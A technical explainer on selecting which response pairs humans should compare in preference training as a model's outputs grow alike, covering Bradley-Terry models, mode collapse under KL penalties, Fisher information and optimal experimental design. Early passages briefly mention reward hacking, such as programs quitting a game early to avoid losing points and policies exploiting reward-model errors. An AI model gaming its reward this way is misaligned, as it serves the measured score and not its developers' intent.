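# Choosing which response pairs humans should compare as a model's outputs converge

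## What are comparison labels for, and why do a model's answers grow alike?

Preference training improves a language model by having people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each choice is called a label. Developers rely on labels for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or clarity. Each label takes a person time, so someone has to decide which pairs people will see. A simple method is to draw two answers from the model at random. This works less well as training goes on, because the model's answers to a prompt become more alike while each label takes as much time as before.

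Learning from human comparisons is older than chatbots. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward, and a designer has to write the function that computes the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases where that function rewarded behaviour the designer didn't want, including programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues proposed inferring the objective from people's comparisons of behaviours instead. A judge can compare two attempts at a task without being able to perform it well. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that comparing two replies from a language model is often much easier than writing the ideal one.

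### One round of training

A model has usually gone through two stages of training before it learns from comparison labels. Pretraining on a large body of text teaches it language and general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. The result is a policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

The developer samples answers from the policy and shows two of them to a person, who picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments, in which the two answers came from different models. The user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer. The developer uses many such labels to fit a reward model, a network that takes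 a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, its estimate of the answer's reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. If the developer runs another round, the adjusted policy can supply the new answers. A pair is called on-policy when both answers come from the current policy.

### From rewards to win probabilities

The reward itself is hidden. People only report which answer they prefer, and they are not consistent about it, so the developer needs a formula that links rewards to verdicts. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

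P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and their difference is the reward gap. With a gap of 0, each answer wins 50% of the time. The better answer wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 88% of the time with a gap of 2.

The Thurstone model has the same shape with the normal distribution function Φ in place of the logistic function σ:

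P(A beats B) = Φ(r_A − r_B)

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat this choice as an assumption about the noise in people's judgments. Any increasing function F works if F(t) = 1 − F(−t), meaning that swapping the two answers swaps their chances of winning. In practice, the choice makes little difference for close pairs. Dividing the gap by about 1.7 before applying Φ gives 0.72 and 0.88 for gaps of 1 and 2, almost the same as the Bradley-Terry figures. The models differ more on lopsided pairs. At a gap of 5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the lower-scoring answer will win about 7 times in 1,000, while the rescaled Thurstone model predicts fewer than 2.

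Both models' predictions depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so developers can learn reward differences within a prompt from comparisons, but not absolute levels. The developer fits the reward model by looking for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. Under Bradley-Terry, this means maximising the sum of log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all labelled pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

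### The penalty, and how it concentrates a policy

Any reward model makes mistakes, because it rests on a finite set of noisy labels, and a policy that climbs its scores without limit will end up exploiting them. Developers therefore keep a reference policy, typically the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. They look for the policy π that maximises

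average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets the price of departure. (Notation varies: Liu and colleagues write τ for it, and Halpern and colleagues use β for its inverse.) The problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

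π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. A line of algebra shows why. The objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π is π*.

Dividing the reward by a small β before taking the exponential magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose a prompt has three answers with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reference policy favours the worst one.

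| Policy | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 0.5) | Answer C (reward 1) | Chance that two random draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

People would choose C over B only 62% of the time, yet at β = 0.1 the policy produces C about 99 times as often as B. Two randomly drawn responses are then almost always the same. At β = 1, the policy is slightly more varied than the reference, because training has made an answer that was rare under the reference more likely. So preference training does not always make a policy less varied.

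The usual settings are at the narrow end, though. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts the values of β in common use between 0.01 and 0.1, and proves that the optimal policy greatly over-represents the majority when people disagree. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and 60% of people prefer one of them, the Bradley-Terry gap is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives the majority's choice 98% of the time.

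*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that narrowing depends more on the size of β and the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities than on the direction of the KL divergence. Many researchers hold that this direction concentrates the policy on a single peak and that the opposite direction would spread it over several, but the paper shows that this intuition does not carry over reliably to this kind of training. Even equal rewards tend to leave one peak. If two answers are equally good, the exponential factors cancel, and an answer that was 50 times as likely as the other under the reference policy stays 50 times as likely. In such cases the target itself is narrow, so a better optimiser would only reach it sooner.

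*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents a method, DPO, that has the same objective but needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward gap, and the Bradley-Terry probability of a label depends only on the policy and the reference. DPO adjusts the policy directly to make the labels probable. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair incorrectly.

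### How far answers converge in practice

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) contains the fullest recent measurement. It covers 13 saved versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models with 7 billion parameters, with 16 answers sampled for each prompt across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. The main measure is the average distance in meaning between two answers, computed from numerical representations of the text, with 0 for identical content. It falls from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished "Think" model, which reasons at length before answering, and to 0.11 in the "Instruct" model, which answers directly. On a related measure, the 16 answers amount to about 3.4 distinct ones before post-training and 1.8 after it. For grade-school mathematics, the final figure is 1.3.

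Karouzos and colleagues could also see which stages of training reduced the variety of Olmo's answers, because its developers released the model after each stage. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity in meaning.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | +4 | −5 |
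| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Preference training is not the only cause. The Think model lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned from the outputs of just two other models, before any preference training. In a case like that, even the first batch of labels would go to pairs from a policy with little variety. The Instruct model still had variety when DPO began, and DPO reduced it. The two models are not perfectly comparable, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, and a GPT model rather than a person judged some of Instruct's preference pairs.

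*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's outputs either less or more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. Most of the evidence on preference training shows outputs becoming less varied.

Wording is a poor guide to whether a model's answers have grown alike. On story prompts, the Think model's variety of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the scale Karouzos and colleagues use, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Two stories can share almost no phrases and still have nearly the same content, so a developer who picks pairs by how different their wording is may gain very little.

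These measurements cover whole sets of answers, whereas Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the pairs themselves in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They ran repeated rounds of DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored its own answers, and each pair contained its highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. Over four rounds, the quality gap within pairs, as judged by a separate model (GPT-4o-mini), shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar. The experiment used no human labels, and a model that grades itself may drift in ways that people would correct. But these pairs had the widest gaps available by the model's own scores, so random pairs from the same model would probably have been even closer.

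### Good answers and merely typical ones

Some of this convergence is welcome. Wrong answers differ from one another in many ways, so a model that stops making mistakes will look less varied even if it keeps every correct approach it had. To separate this effect from a loss of correct approaches, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in diversity remained, so nearly all of it came from errors disappearing. On mathematics, 57–64% remained, and on IFEval, a test of following explicit formatting instructions, 83% did. The HumanEval result is consistent with a finding by Shypula and colleagues, reported in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a 2026 review of diversity research. They found that preference-tuned models vary less in the form of their code but write more programs that are both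 valid and different in substance, mainly because more of their programs work.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that models narrow onto typical answers because people favour familiar text, and training on their judgments passes that preference on to the model. They write the reward as true quality plus α × log π_ref(y), where π_ref(y), the reference policy's probability of the answer, stands in for how conventional the answer is. They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model as the reference policy and 0.65 with another, both far from zero. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and a more conventional answer may be easier to read, so part of the effect could be a sound preference for clarity.

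In the formula for the optimal policy, this bias in the reward raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β, which is greater than 1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The HelpSteer fit used log-probability per token, or word fragment, so its α does not translate directly into an exponent for whole answers. As an example of a narrow policy, the same work reports that Claude 4 Sonnet named California 95 of the 100 times it was asked to name a US state. It also reports that the diversity score of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO.

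More labels of the same kind would not remove this bias, because it is in the judgments themselves, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* argues that such effects persist as preference data grow. A typical answer can also be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking its single best guess, because the models had converged on the misconception.

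Labelers may have little left to correct when a policy has narrowed onto good answers, but when it has narrowed onto typical ones, there may be better answers that random on-policy pairs will rarely show them. In both cases many of the pairs are near-duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues write that comparisons among those "provide little new signal".

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 more labels and must decide which response pairs to label. Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine unknown quantities, is one way to compare the candidates. The obvious next step is to use the labels already collected to choose new pairs, but it is harder to determine how much robustness this adaptive selection gives up if the early labels, or the preference model behind them, are wrong.

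## How much does one comparison teach when two answers are similar?

Two pieces of advice about choosing pairs for people to label seem to conflict. One is to choose pairs whose verdict is hard to predict, since a predictable verdict adds nothing. The other is to avoid near-duplicates, since they leave the labeler nothing to judge. But verdicts on near-duplicates are among the hardest to predict, because the labeler chooses almost at random. The Fisher information of a single label shows when each piece of advice holds.

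### The information in one label

Suppose each answer y has a list of numerical features φ(y), such as measures of its length or politeness, and its reward is the weighted sum w·φ(y). The developer collects labels to estimate the unknown weights w. For answers A and B, let δ = φ(A) − φ(B) be the feature difference. The reward gap is then w·δ, and under the Bradley-Terry model A wins with probability p = σ(w·δ).

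Set h = 1 if the labeler picks A and h = 0 if the labeler picks B. The log-probability of the label is

h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to w works out as (h − p)δ. This slope measures how hard one label pulls on the estimate of w. An expected verdict pulls weakly, a surprising one pulls strongly, and both pull only along δ. At the true weights the pulls average to zero, because h averages to p. Fisher information measures how widely they spread. Since h has variance p(1 − p), the information in one label is

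I = p(1 − p) δδᵀ

where δδᵀ is the matrix with the product δᵢδⱼ in row i and column j.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, sum this quantity over all the labelled pairs to choose training data for reward models. With many labels, the inverse of the sum approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so doubling the information halves the variance. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when either answer is equally likely to win and falls towards zero as the verdict becomes certain. Their example is a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the ability of either. The other factor, δδᵀ, grows with the square of the feature difference and is zero when the two answers have the same features.

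The Thurstone model changes only the weight in front of δδᵀ. For any smooth function F that turns a reward gap t into a win probability, the weight is F′(t)² / (F(t)(1 − F(t))). The logistic function has F′ = F(1 − F), which gives back p(1 − p). For the normal distribution function, *Locally D-optimal Designs for a Wider Class of Non-linear Models* (2018) gives the weight as

Φ′(t)² / (Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)))

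At a tie, Φ′(0)² is 1/(2π) and the denominator is 1/4, so the Thurstone weight is 2/π, about 0.64. It exceeds the Bradley-Terry weight of 0.25 only because the two models use different units for reward. Dividing the gap by 1.7, as before, lowers the Thurstone weight at a tie to 0.22. After this rescaling, the two weights still nearly agree at a gap of 5 (0.0059 for Thurstone and 0.0066 for Bradley-Terry), but at a gap of 8 the Thurstone weight is about 30 times smaller.

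### A worked case with one feature

With a single feature and a true weight of w = 1, the reward gap equals δ and the information is p(1 − p)δ².

| Feature difference δ | Chance that the better answer wins | p(1 − p) | Information in one label | Labels needed, relative to the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 0.0025 | 176 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
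| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.17 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.021 | 20 |

The best pair to compare is far from a tie, with the better answer winning 92% of the time. Suppose we want to tell whether the weight is 1 or 2. At δ = 0.1, the better answer would win 52.5% of the time if the weight is 1 and 55% if it is 2, so telling them apart takes a great many labels. At δ = 2.4, the rates are 92% and 99%, so a modest number of wins by the worse answer points to the smaller weight. At δ = 5, both rates exceed 99%, so most batches of labels would look the same under either weight.

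For small differences, p(1 − p) is almost exactly 0.25, so the information is about δ²/4, and halving the difference quadruples the number of labels needed. A developer who collected 10,000 labels on pairs with δ = 0.1 would learn as much about w as from 57 labels on the best pair. The difference doesn't have to be exactly at the peak, though, since any value between about 1.1 and 4.5 gives at least half of the maximum information.

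One comparison teaches the most about the weight w when the reward gap is 2.4, so the best feature difference depends on w. If w were 2, the best difference would be 1.2. Choosing the best pair therefore takes some knowledge of w, which is what the labels are collected to estimate. Any theory of good designs has to deal with this circularity.

### When a near-tie is the best pair

Much of the advice to compare near-ties comes from problems where the alternatives have no shared features. *The Semi-algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) studies this older form of the model, which statisticians used to rank chess players and analyse taste tests of pork. Each alternative has its own score, and a result for one alternative provides information about another only through comparisons.

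The same formula covers the special case where answer i has a feature list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The feature difference between any two distinct answers then has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so its size stays the same however close their scores are. Only p(1 − p) varies from pair to pair, and it is largest at a tie. A pair with a score gap of 5 needs about 38 times as many labels as a tied pair to give the same information. Similarly, a game between two equally strong chess players still bears on both their ratings. The exception, as Kahle and colleagues note, is comparing an alternative with itself, which gives no information.

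A reward model cannot give every answer its own parameter, because it has to score answers that nobody has labelled. It scores them using features that answers share, so two different answers can look nearly identical to the model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proves guarantees for DPO that require each prompt to have candidate answers with sufficiently different features. This requirement holds automatically when every answer has its own parameter, but it can fail when answers share features. If the candidates are all near-duplicates, some directions of w stay unknown no matter how many labels the developer buys.

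The two pieces of advice therefore concern different quantities. A near-tie has a small w·δ, while a near-duplicate has a small δ. A small δ makes w·δ small too unless the weights are very large, so near-duplicates are generally near-ties. Many near-ties, however, are not near-duplicates. Take two features, clarity and warmth, each with a weight of 1, and add up the information about the two weights:

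| Pair | Feature difference (clarity, warmth) | Reward gap | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.005 |
| One clearer, one warmer | (2, −2) | 0 | 2 |
| One better on both | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.14 |

The first two verdicts are equally unpredictable, but the one on the pair with a real trade-off provides 400 times as much information. Asking people to compare near-tied answers is therefore useful when the answers differ in ways that offset each other, but not when they are nearly identical.

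Even a good near-tie like the clearer-against-warmer pair shows only how people trade clarity for warmth, not how strongly they respond when both improve together. More generally, suppose the developer knows the weights up to a common multiplier s. The information about s in one label is p(1 − p)(w·δ)². This is the one-feature formula again, so it peaks at a gap of 2.4 and is zero at an exact tie. A dataset made entirely of ties would leave the scale of the rewards unknown, so the developer could not predict how sharply a given β would concentrate the policy.

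Designers of consumer surveys have worked out which pairs to compare when the options are nearly tied. *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (Nyarko, 2019) considers products with two-level attributes and assumes that all the weights are zero, so every pair is a tie. The information from a comparison is then proportional to δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the two products' feature vectors. The best pairs for estimating each attribute's separate effect differ in every attribute shown.

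Choosing the pair with the most differences fails when preferences depend on a combination of attributes. For example, people may like brevity in an informal answer and dislike it in a formal one. If each attribute is coded as +1 or −1 and the combination is their product, changing both attributes leaves the product the same, so two answers that differ in both don't differ in the combination. Nyarko finds that the best pairs for learning about combinations of two attributes differ in about half of the attributes. How different two answers are therefore depends on which features the learner needs to weigh, and a general dissimilarity score can miss those features.

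### Two assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes the labeler's judgment is equally noisy for every pair, which may overstate the noise when two answers differ in only one respect. *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the Thurstone model for products with several attributes. In the standard version, the judge's impression of each attribute fluctuates independently for the two products. In the other version, if two products have the same level of an attribute, the fluctuation is also the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison.

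The conclusion is quite different in the second version. If the products differ in d attributes, the noise variance is proportional to d, and the weight on a tied pair is proportional to 1/d. The squared feature difference grows in proportion to d, which offsets the lower weight. On average, a tied pair that differs in one attribute therefore carries as much total information as one that differs in all of them, though the first pair's information is only about that one attribute.

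Something similar plausibly happens with text, where a labeler would spot a factual error more reliably if the two answers were otherwise identical. This is a reason to consider deliberate edits that change one thing people care about. It gives little reason to compare the near-duplicates that a narrow policy produces by chance, because those often differ only in phrasing.

The formula also assumes fixed features, whereas a neural reward model learns its own. Shen and colleagues handle this by treating the values in the network's last hidden layer as φ(y) and the final linear layer as w. A more general approach replaces δ with the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, which describe how each reward would respond to small changes in the network's parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) does this with a Kalman filter,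 a method that updates an estimate and its uncertainty after each observation. The slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p), again multiplies the difference. In DPO, the reward gap comes from the policy's own probabilities, so Han and colleagues use the gradient of that implied gap. If a parameter change would raise the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, the gap would stay the same, so the label carries no information about that change.

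Two answers may also look identical in the last layer because the network has not yet learned to represent a difference that people would notice at once. The formula then assigns the pair almost no value, even though labels on such pairs might be what the network needs to improve its features. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the embeddings (the numerical representations of text given to the reward model) already capturing what matters.

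### Why narrowing makes random pairs less informative

For pairs that the policy generates at random, one short calculation links narrowing to information. Draw two answers Y and Y′ independently from the policy π for the same prompt, and let μ be the average feature list for that prompt. Then

δ = (φ(Y) − μ) − (φ(Y′) − μ)

When δδᵀ is multiplied out and averaged, the cross terms vanish because the draws are independent. Two copies of the covariance remain:

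average of δδᵀ = 2V(π)

Here V(π) is the covariance of the features among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to analyse repeated rounds of DPO. Because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, the average information in an on-policy label is at most V(π)/2. Variety across prompts does not increase V(π). A policy that gives a different answer to every prompt, but always the same answer to any given prompt, has V(π) = 0.

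The earlier example of three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a sense of scale. Here we treat the reward as a single feature with a weight of 1.

| Policy | Feature variance | Average δ² of a random pair | Average information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.153 | 0.305 | 0.064 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.169 | 0.339 | 0.071 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.062 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.0026 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 |

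Mild training slightly raises the value of a label, but at β = 0.1 a label on a randomly chosen pair is worth about 1/53 as much as under the reference policy. Nearly all of this loss comes from pairs of identical answers, which a developer could discard before paying anyone to read them. Labels on the few remaining pairs would be worth about 0.06 each. Near-duplicates in real text are harder to remove because their wording differs.

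However, on-policy labels do not always become less useful. Kim and colleagues prove that repeated on-policy DPO can converge quickly, because each round brings the policy closer to the target policy, and its answers start to vary in the directions that matter for matching the target. Their proof assumes that the target's features have a variance of at least λ in every direction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels that guarantees a given accuracy in a round grows as 1/λ. At the usual small values of β, the target can itself be very narrow, in which case λ is small and the guarantee requires many labels.

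### An uncertain verdict and an uncertain learner

Fisher information measures how much a label would add at given weights, without accounting for what the learner already knows. Tossing a coin known to be fair teaches nothing about the coin, even though the result is as unpredictable as possible. A coin with either two heads or two tails is just as unpredictable at first, but one toss settles which it is. Similarly, a comparison between two answers can be unpredictable because people are known to be evenly split, or because the learner doesn't yet know which answer they prefer.

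Let Σ be the covariance matrix that expresses the learner's current uncertainty about w. If the learner's beliefs are roughly normal, one more label reduces their entropy, a measure of overall uncertainty, by about

½ log(1 + p(1 − p) δᵀΣδ)

The term p(1 − p) reflects the uncertainty of the verdict, and δᵀΣδ is the variance of the learner's estimate of the reward gap. If the learner's best guess is a tie, so that p = 0.5, and the standard deviation of the estimated gap is 1, the product of the two terms is 0.25. If earlier labels have reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, the product is 0.0025, even though the next verdict is just as unpredictable. For a near-duplicate, δᵀΣδ is tiny before any labels are collected because δ is close to zero, so even a learner who knows nothing about w can be confident that the labeler's choice will be close to a coin toss.

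Near-duplicate answers are a problem for entropy sampling, a common rule that selects the pairs with predicted win probabilities closest to 50%. The rule favors uncertain verdicts whatever the cause, so near-duplicates score almost perfectly. As the policy narrows, they also make up more of the pool. Shen and colleagues describe an alternative, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which selects the pairs whose labels are expected to provide the most information about the learner's parameters.

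*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used the learner's uncertainty to choose which pairs to label, and trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on far fewer labels than a conventional pipeline. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of humans. For each prompt, the policy produced 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the win probability for each pair, and the system requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. The variance is zero if all the networks predict 50%, but 0.16 if half predict 10% and half predict 90%. The average is 50% in both cases, so entropy sampling based on the average prediction would treat the two pairs as equally worth labeling.

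The team printed the most and least informative pairs for two prompts. One asked whether a remark about getting water from lettuce and other foods was negative or positive. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the labeler has to decide which reading of the remark is better.

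The other prompt asked for the main reason behind Executive Order 6102, the 1933 American order against hoarding gold. In the least informative pair, the two sentences were identical except that one had "main rationale behind" where the other had "main reason for". The answers in the most informative pair also gave the same reason, which was to free the Federal Reserve to increase the money supply, but they supported it differently. One gave a bulleted explanation that brought in the gold standard and an earlier proclamation, while the other quoted the article and explained the limit on the Federal Reserve's credit. So a pair can be informative without one answer being right and the other wrong.

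These examples come from the initial reward model, before the ensemble was trained on any labels. Disagreement within the ensemble then probably depends almost entirely on how far apart the two answers are in the network's representations, which would explain why rewordings came last. Asghari and colleagues point out that the ranking changes as labels arrive. Once the ensemble has learned that people will almost certainly prefer one of two answers, the expected information from another label on that pair is small, however different the answers are.

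## Which pairs does optimal experimental design choose?

A developer buying 10,000 labels needs a set of pairs that are informative together. A label carries information about the weights only along the feature difference of its own pair, so labeling the most informative pair 10,000 times would leave the weights unknown in every other direction. Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing such sets.

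A design D gives each candidate pair e a share D(e) of the labels, and the shares add up to 1. Fisher information adds up over independent labels, so the average information per label is

M(D) = Σ D(e) p_e(1 − p_e) δ_e δ_eᵀ

where δ_e is the feature difference of pair e and p_e is the chance that its first answer wins. After n labels, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is roughly M(D)⁻¹/n.

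### Scoring a design

With several unknown weights, one design may estimate the first weight more precisely, and another the second. Statisticians use different methods to reduce M(D) to a single number so they can rank designs.

The D-criterion maximises the determinant of M(D). The plausible weights around the estimate form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det M(D), so a D-optimal design minimises that volume. Changing the units of the features doesn't change which design is optimal, because it multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor.

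The G-criterion is instead based on the variance of predictions. The estimated reward gap for a pair has variance δᵀM(D)⁻¹δ/n, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest such variance among the candidate pairs. The criterion can also guide which answers to generate.

The simplest trace criterion, the A-criterion, minimises tr(M(D)⁻¹), the sum of the variances of the weights. A weighted version minimises tr(W M(D)⁻¹), where the matrix W sets how heavily each kind of error counts.

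These criteria can disagree sharply. Suppose only two pairs are available, one whose answers differ by 2 in clarity and one whose answers differ by 0.5 in warmth. If either answer in a pair is equally likely to win, a label on the clarity pair has an information of 1 and a label on the warmth pair has 1/16.

| Criterion | What it minimises | Share for the clarity pair | Share for the warmth pair |
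|---|---|---|---|
| D | Volume of the region of plausible weights | 50% | 50% |
| G | Largest variance of a predicted reward gap | 50% | 50% |
| A | Sum of the variances of the two weights | 20% | 80% |
| Weighted trace | The same sum, with clarity counting 100 times as much | 71% | 29% |

The A-criterion sends most of the labels to the warmth pair because each label on that pair provides so little information. This makes sense only if the developer needs to know the warmth weight. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the A-criterion to get a short confidence interval for each score, and offers the D-criterion for readers who care about all the scores jointly. Recent work on choosing pairs for language models has mostly used the D- and G-criteria, according to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026).

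The D- and G-criteria agree in the table for a general reason. Multiplying each pair's δᵀM(D)⁻¹δ by p(1 − p) and averaging over the design gives tr(M(D)⁻¹M(D)), which equals k, the number of unknown weights. The largest value therefore can't be below k. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a central tool for Kahle and colleagues, a design is D-optimal exactly when no pair's value exceeds k. If all verdicts are coin tosses, p(1 − p) is the same for every pair, so the D-optimal design also has the smallest possible worst-case variance. The theorem also provides a test for improving a design, because when some pair's value exceeds k, moving a few labels to that pair makes the design better.

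All of this assumes that M(D)⁻¹/n is a good approximation, which is doubtful when labels are few. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) offers partial reassurance by proving that the same quantities limit how accurate any estimator can be with a finite number of labels: the trace limits accuracy for the weights as a whole, and the variance along a comparison limits accuracy for that comparison. But the paper also points out that an invertible information matrix does not guarantee a finite estimate. If every label agrees with some set of weights, doubling those weights makes the labels more probable, so the best-fitting weights grow without bound. With a small budget, this can happen even when the design scores well on these criteria.

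### Designing before the rewards are known

M(D) contains the win probabilities, so the best design depends on the unknown rewards. Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is best for one particular set of rewards. They have several ways to choose a design when they don't know the true rewards.

One option is to assume that raters are indifferent, so that p(1 − p) is 1/4 for every pair. Kahle and colleagues find that, for four alternatives that each have their own score, the D-optimal design then gives each of the six pairs a sixth of the labels. By continuity, the best shares are nearly equal when the scores are close.

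This assumption makes a design less efficient as the alternatives move apart. *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) measures the loss with D-efficiency, which compares a design's determinant with the best possible one. A D-efficiency of 0.5 means that the design needs twice as many observations as the best design. In the paper's simulation, people chose the best of three alternatives taken from a set of six, which allows 20 choice sets. The scores were drawn from a normal distribution 1,000 times for each amount of spread.

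| Standard deviation of the scores | Efficiency of equal shares | Choice sets used by the best design, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 11.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 5.9 |

Equal shares did much better on real data in which the alternatives were close. For 633 matches between 13 cricket teams in the Indian Premier League, playing every pairing equally often would have had an efficiency of 0.99, compared with 0.78 for the actual schedule. The assumption of indifference becomes more accurate as a policy narrows to answers of similar quality.

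Another way is to plug in a guess, such as rewards estimated from last month's labels. A more cautious developer can average over a prior, choosing the design with the best average score across many plausible sets of rewards. Averaging takes a lot of computation when there are many candidate pairs, and Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid it with an approximation. They start with a normal prior on the weights but replace the logistic model with a linear one, which removes p(1 − p) from the information matrix. The aim is then to maximise

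log det(λI + Σ δ_e δ_eᵀ)

over the chosen pairs, where λ reflects the strength of the prior. Nothing in this formula depends on the rewards, so the developer can choose the whole batch before anyone labels a pair.

Finding the best batch exactly is computationally intractable, so Guo and colleagues build one greedily. At each step they add the pair with the largest δᵀA⁻¹δ, where A is the matrix inside the determinant for the pairs chosen so far. A pair of nearly identical answers scores low, as does a pair that resembles those already in the batch. Because of these diminishing returns, the greedy batch gains at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of what the best batch would. The same answers appear in many pairs, and the team used this to cut the running time for 100 million candidate pairs from over ten days to less than an hour. The method's weakness is that its formula omits p(1 − p), so it doesn't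 discourage choosing a pair with very different answers and an obvious winner.

The developer can also work in stages. Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment to get rough estimates of the scores, then using the design that is best for those estimates. This is a simple form of adaptive selection.

### When the best design is a path

When each alternative has its own score, a design can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each alternative and a line between any two that people will compare. Röttger and colleagues show that the determinant of M(D) is then a sum over spanning trees, which are sets of lines that connect all the points without forming a loop. Each tree contributes the product of D(e)p_e(1 − p_e) over its lines. If the graph is in separate pieces, it has no spanning tree and the determinant is zero, because we can't tell from the labels how alternatives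 in one piece compare with those in another.

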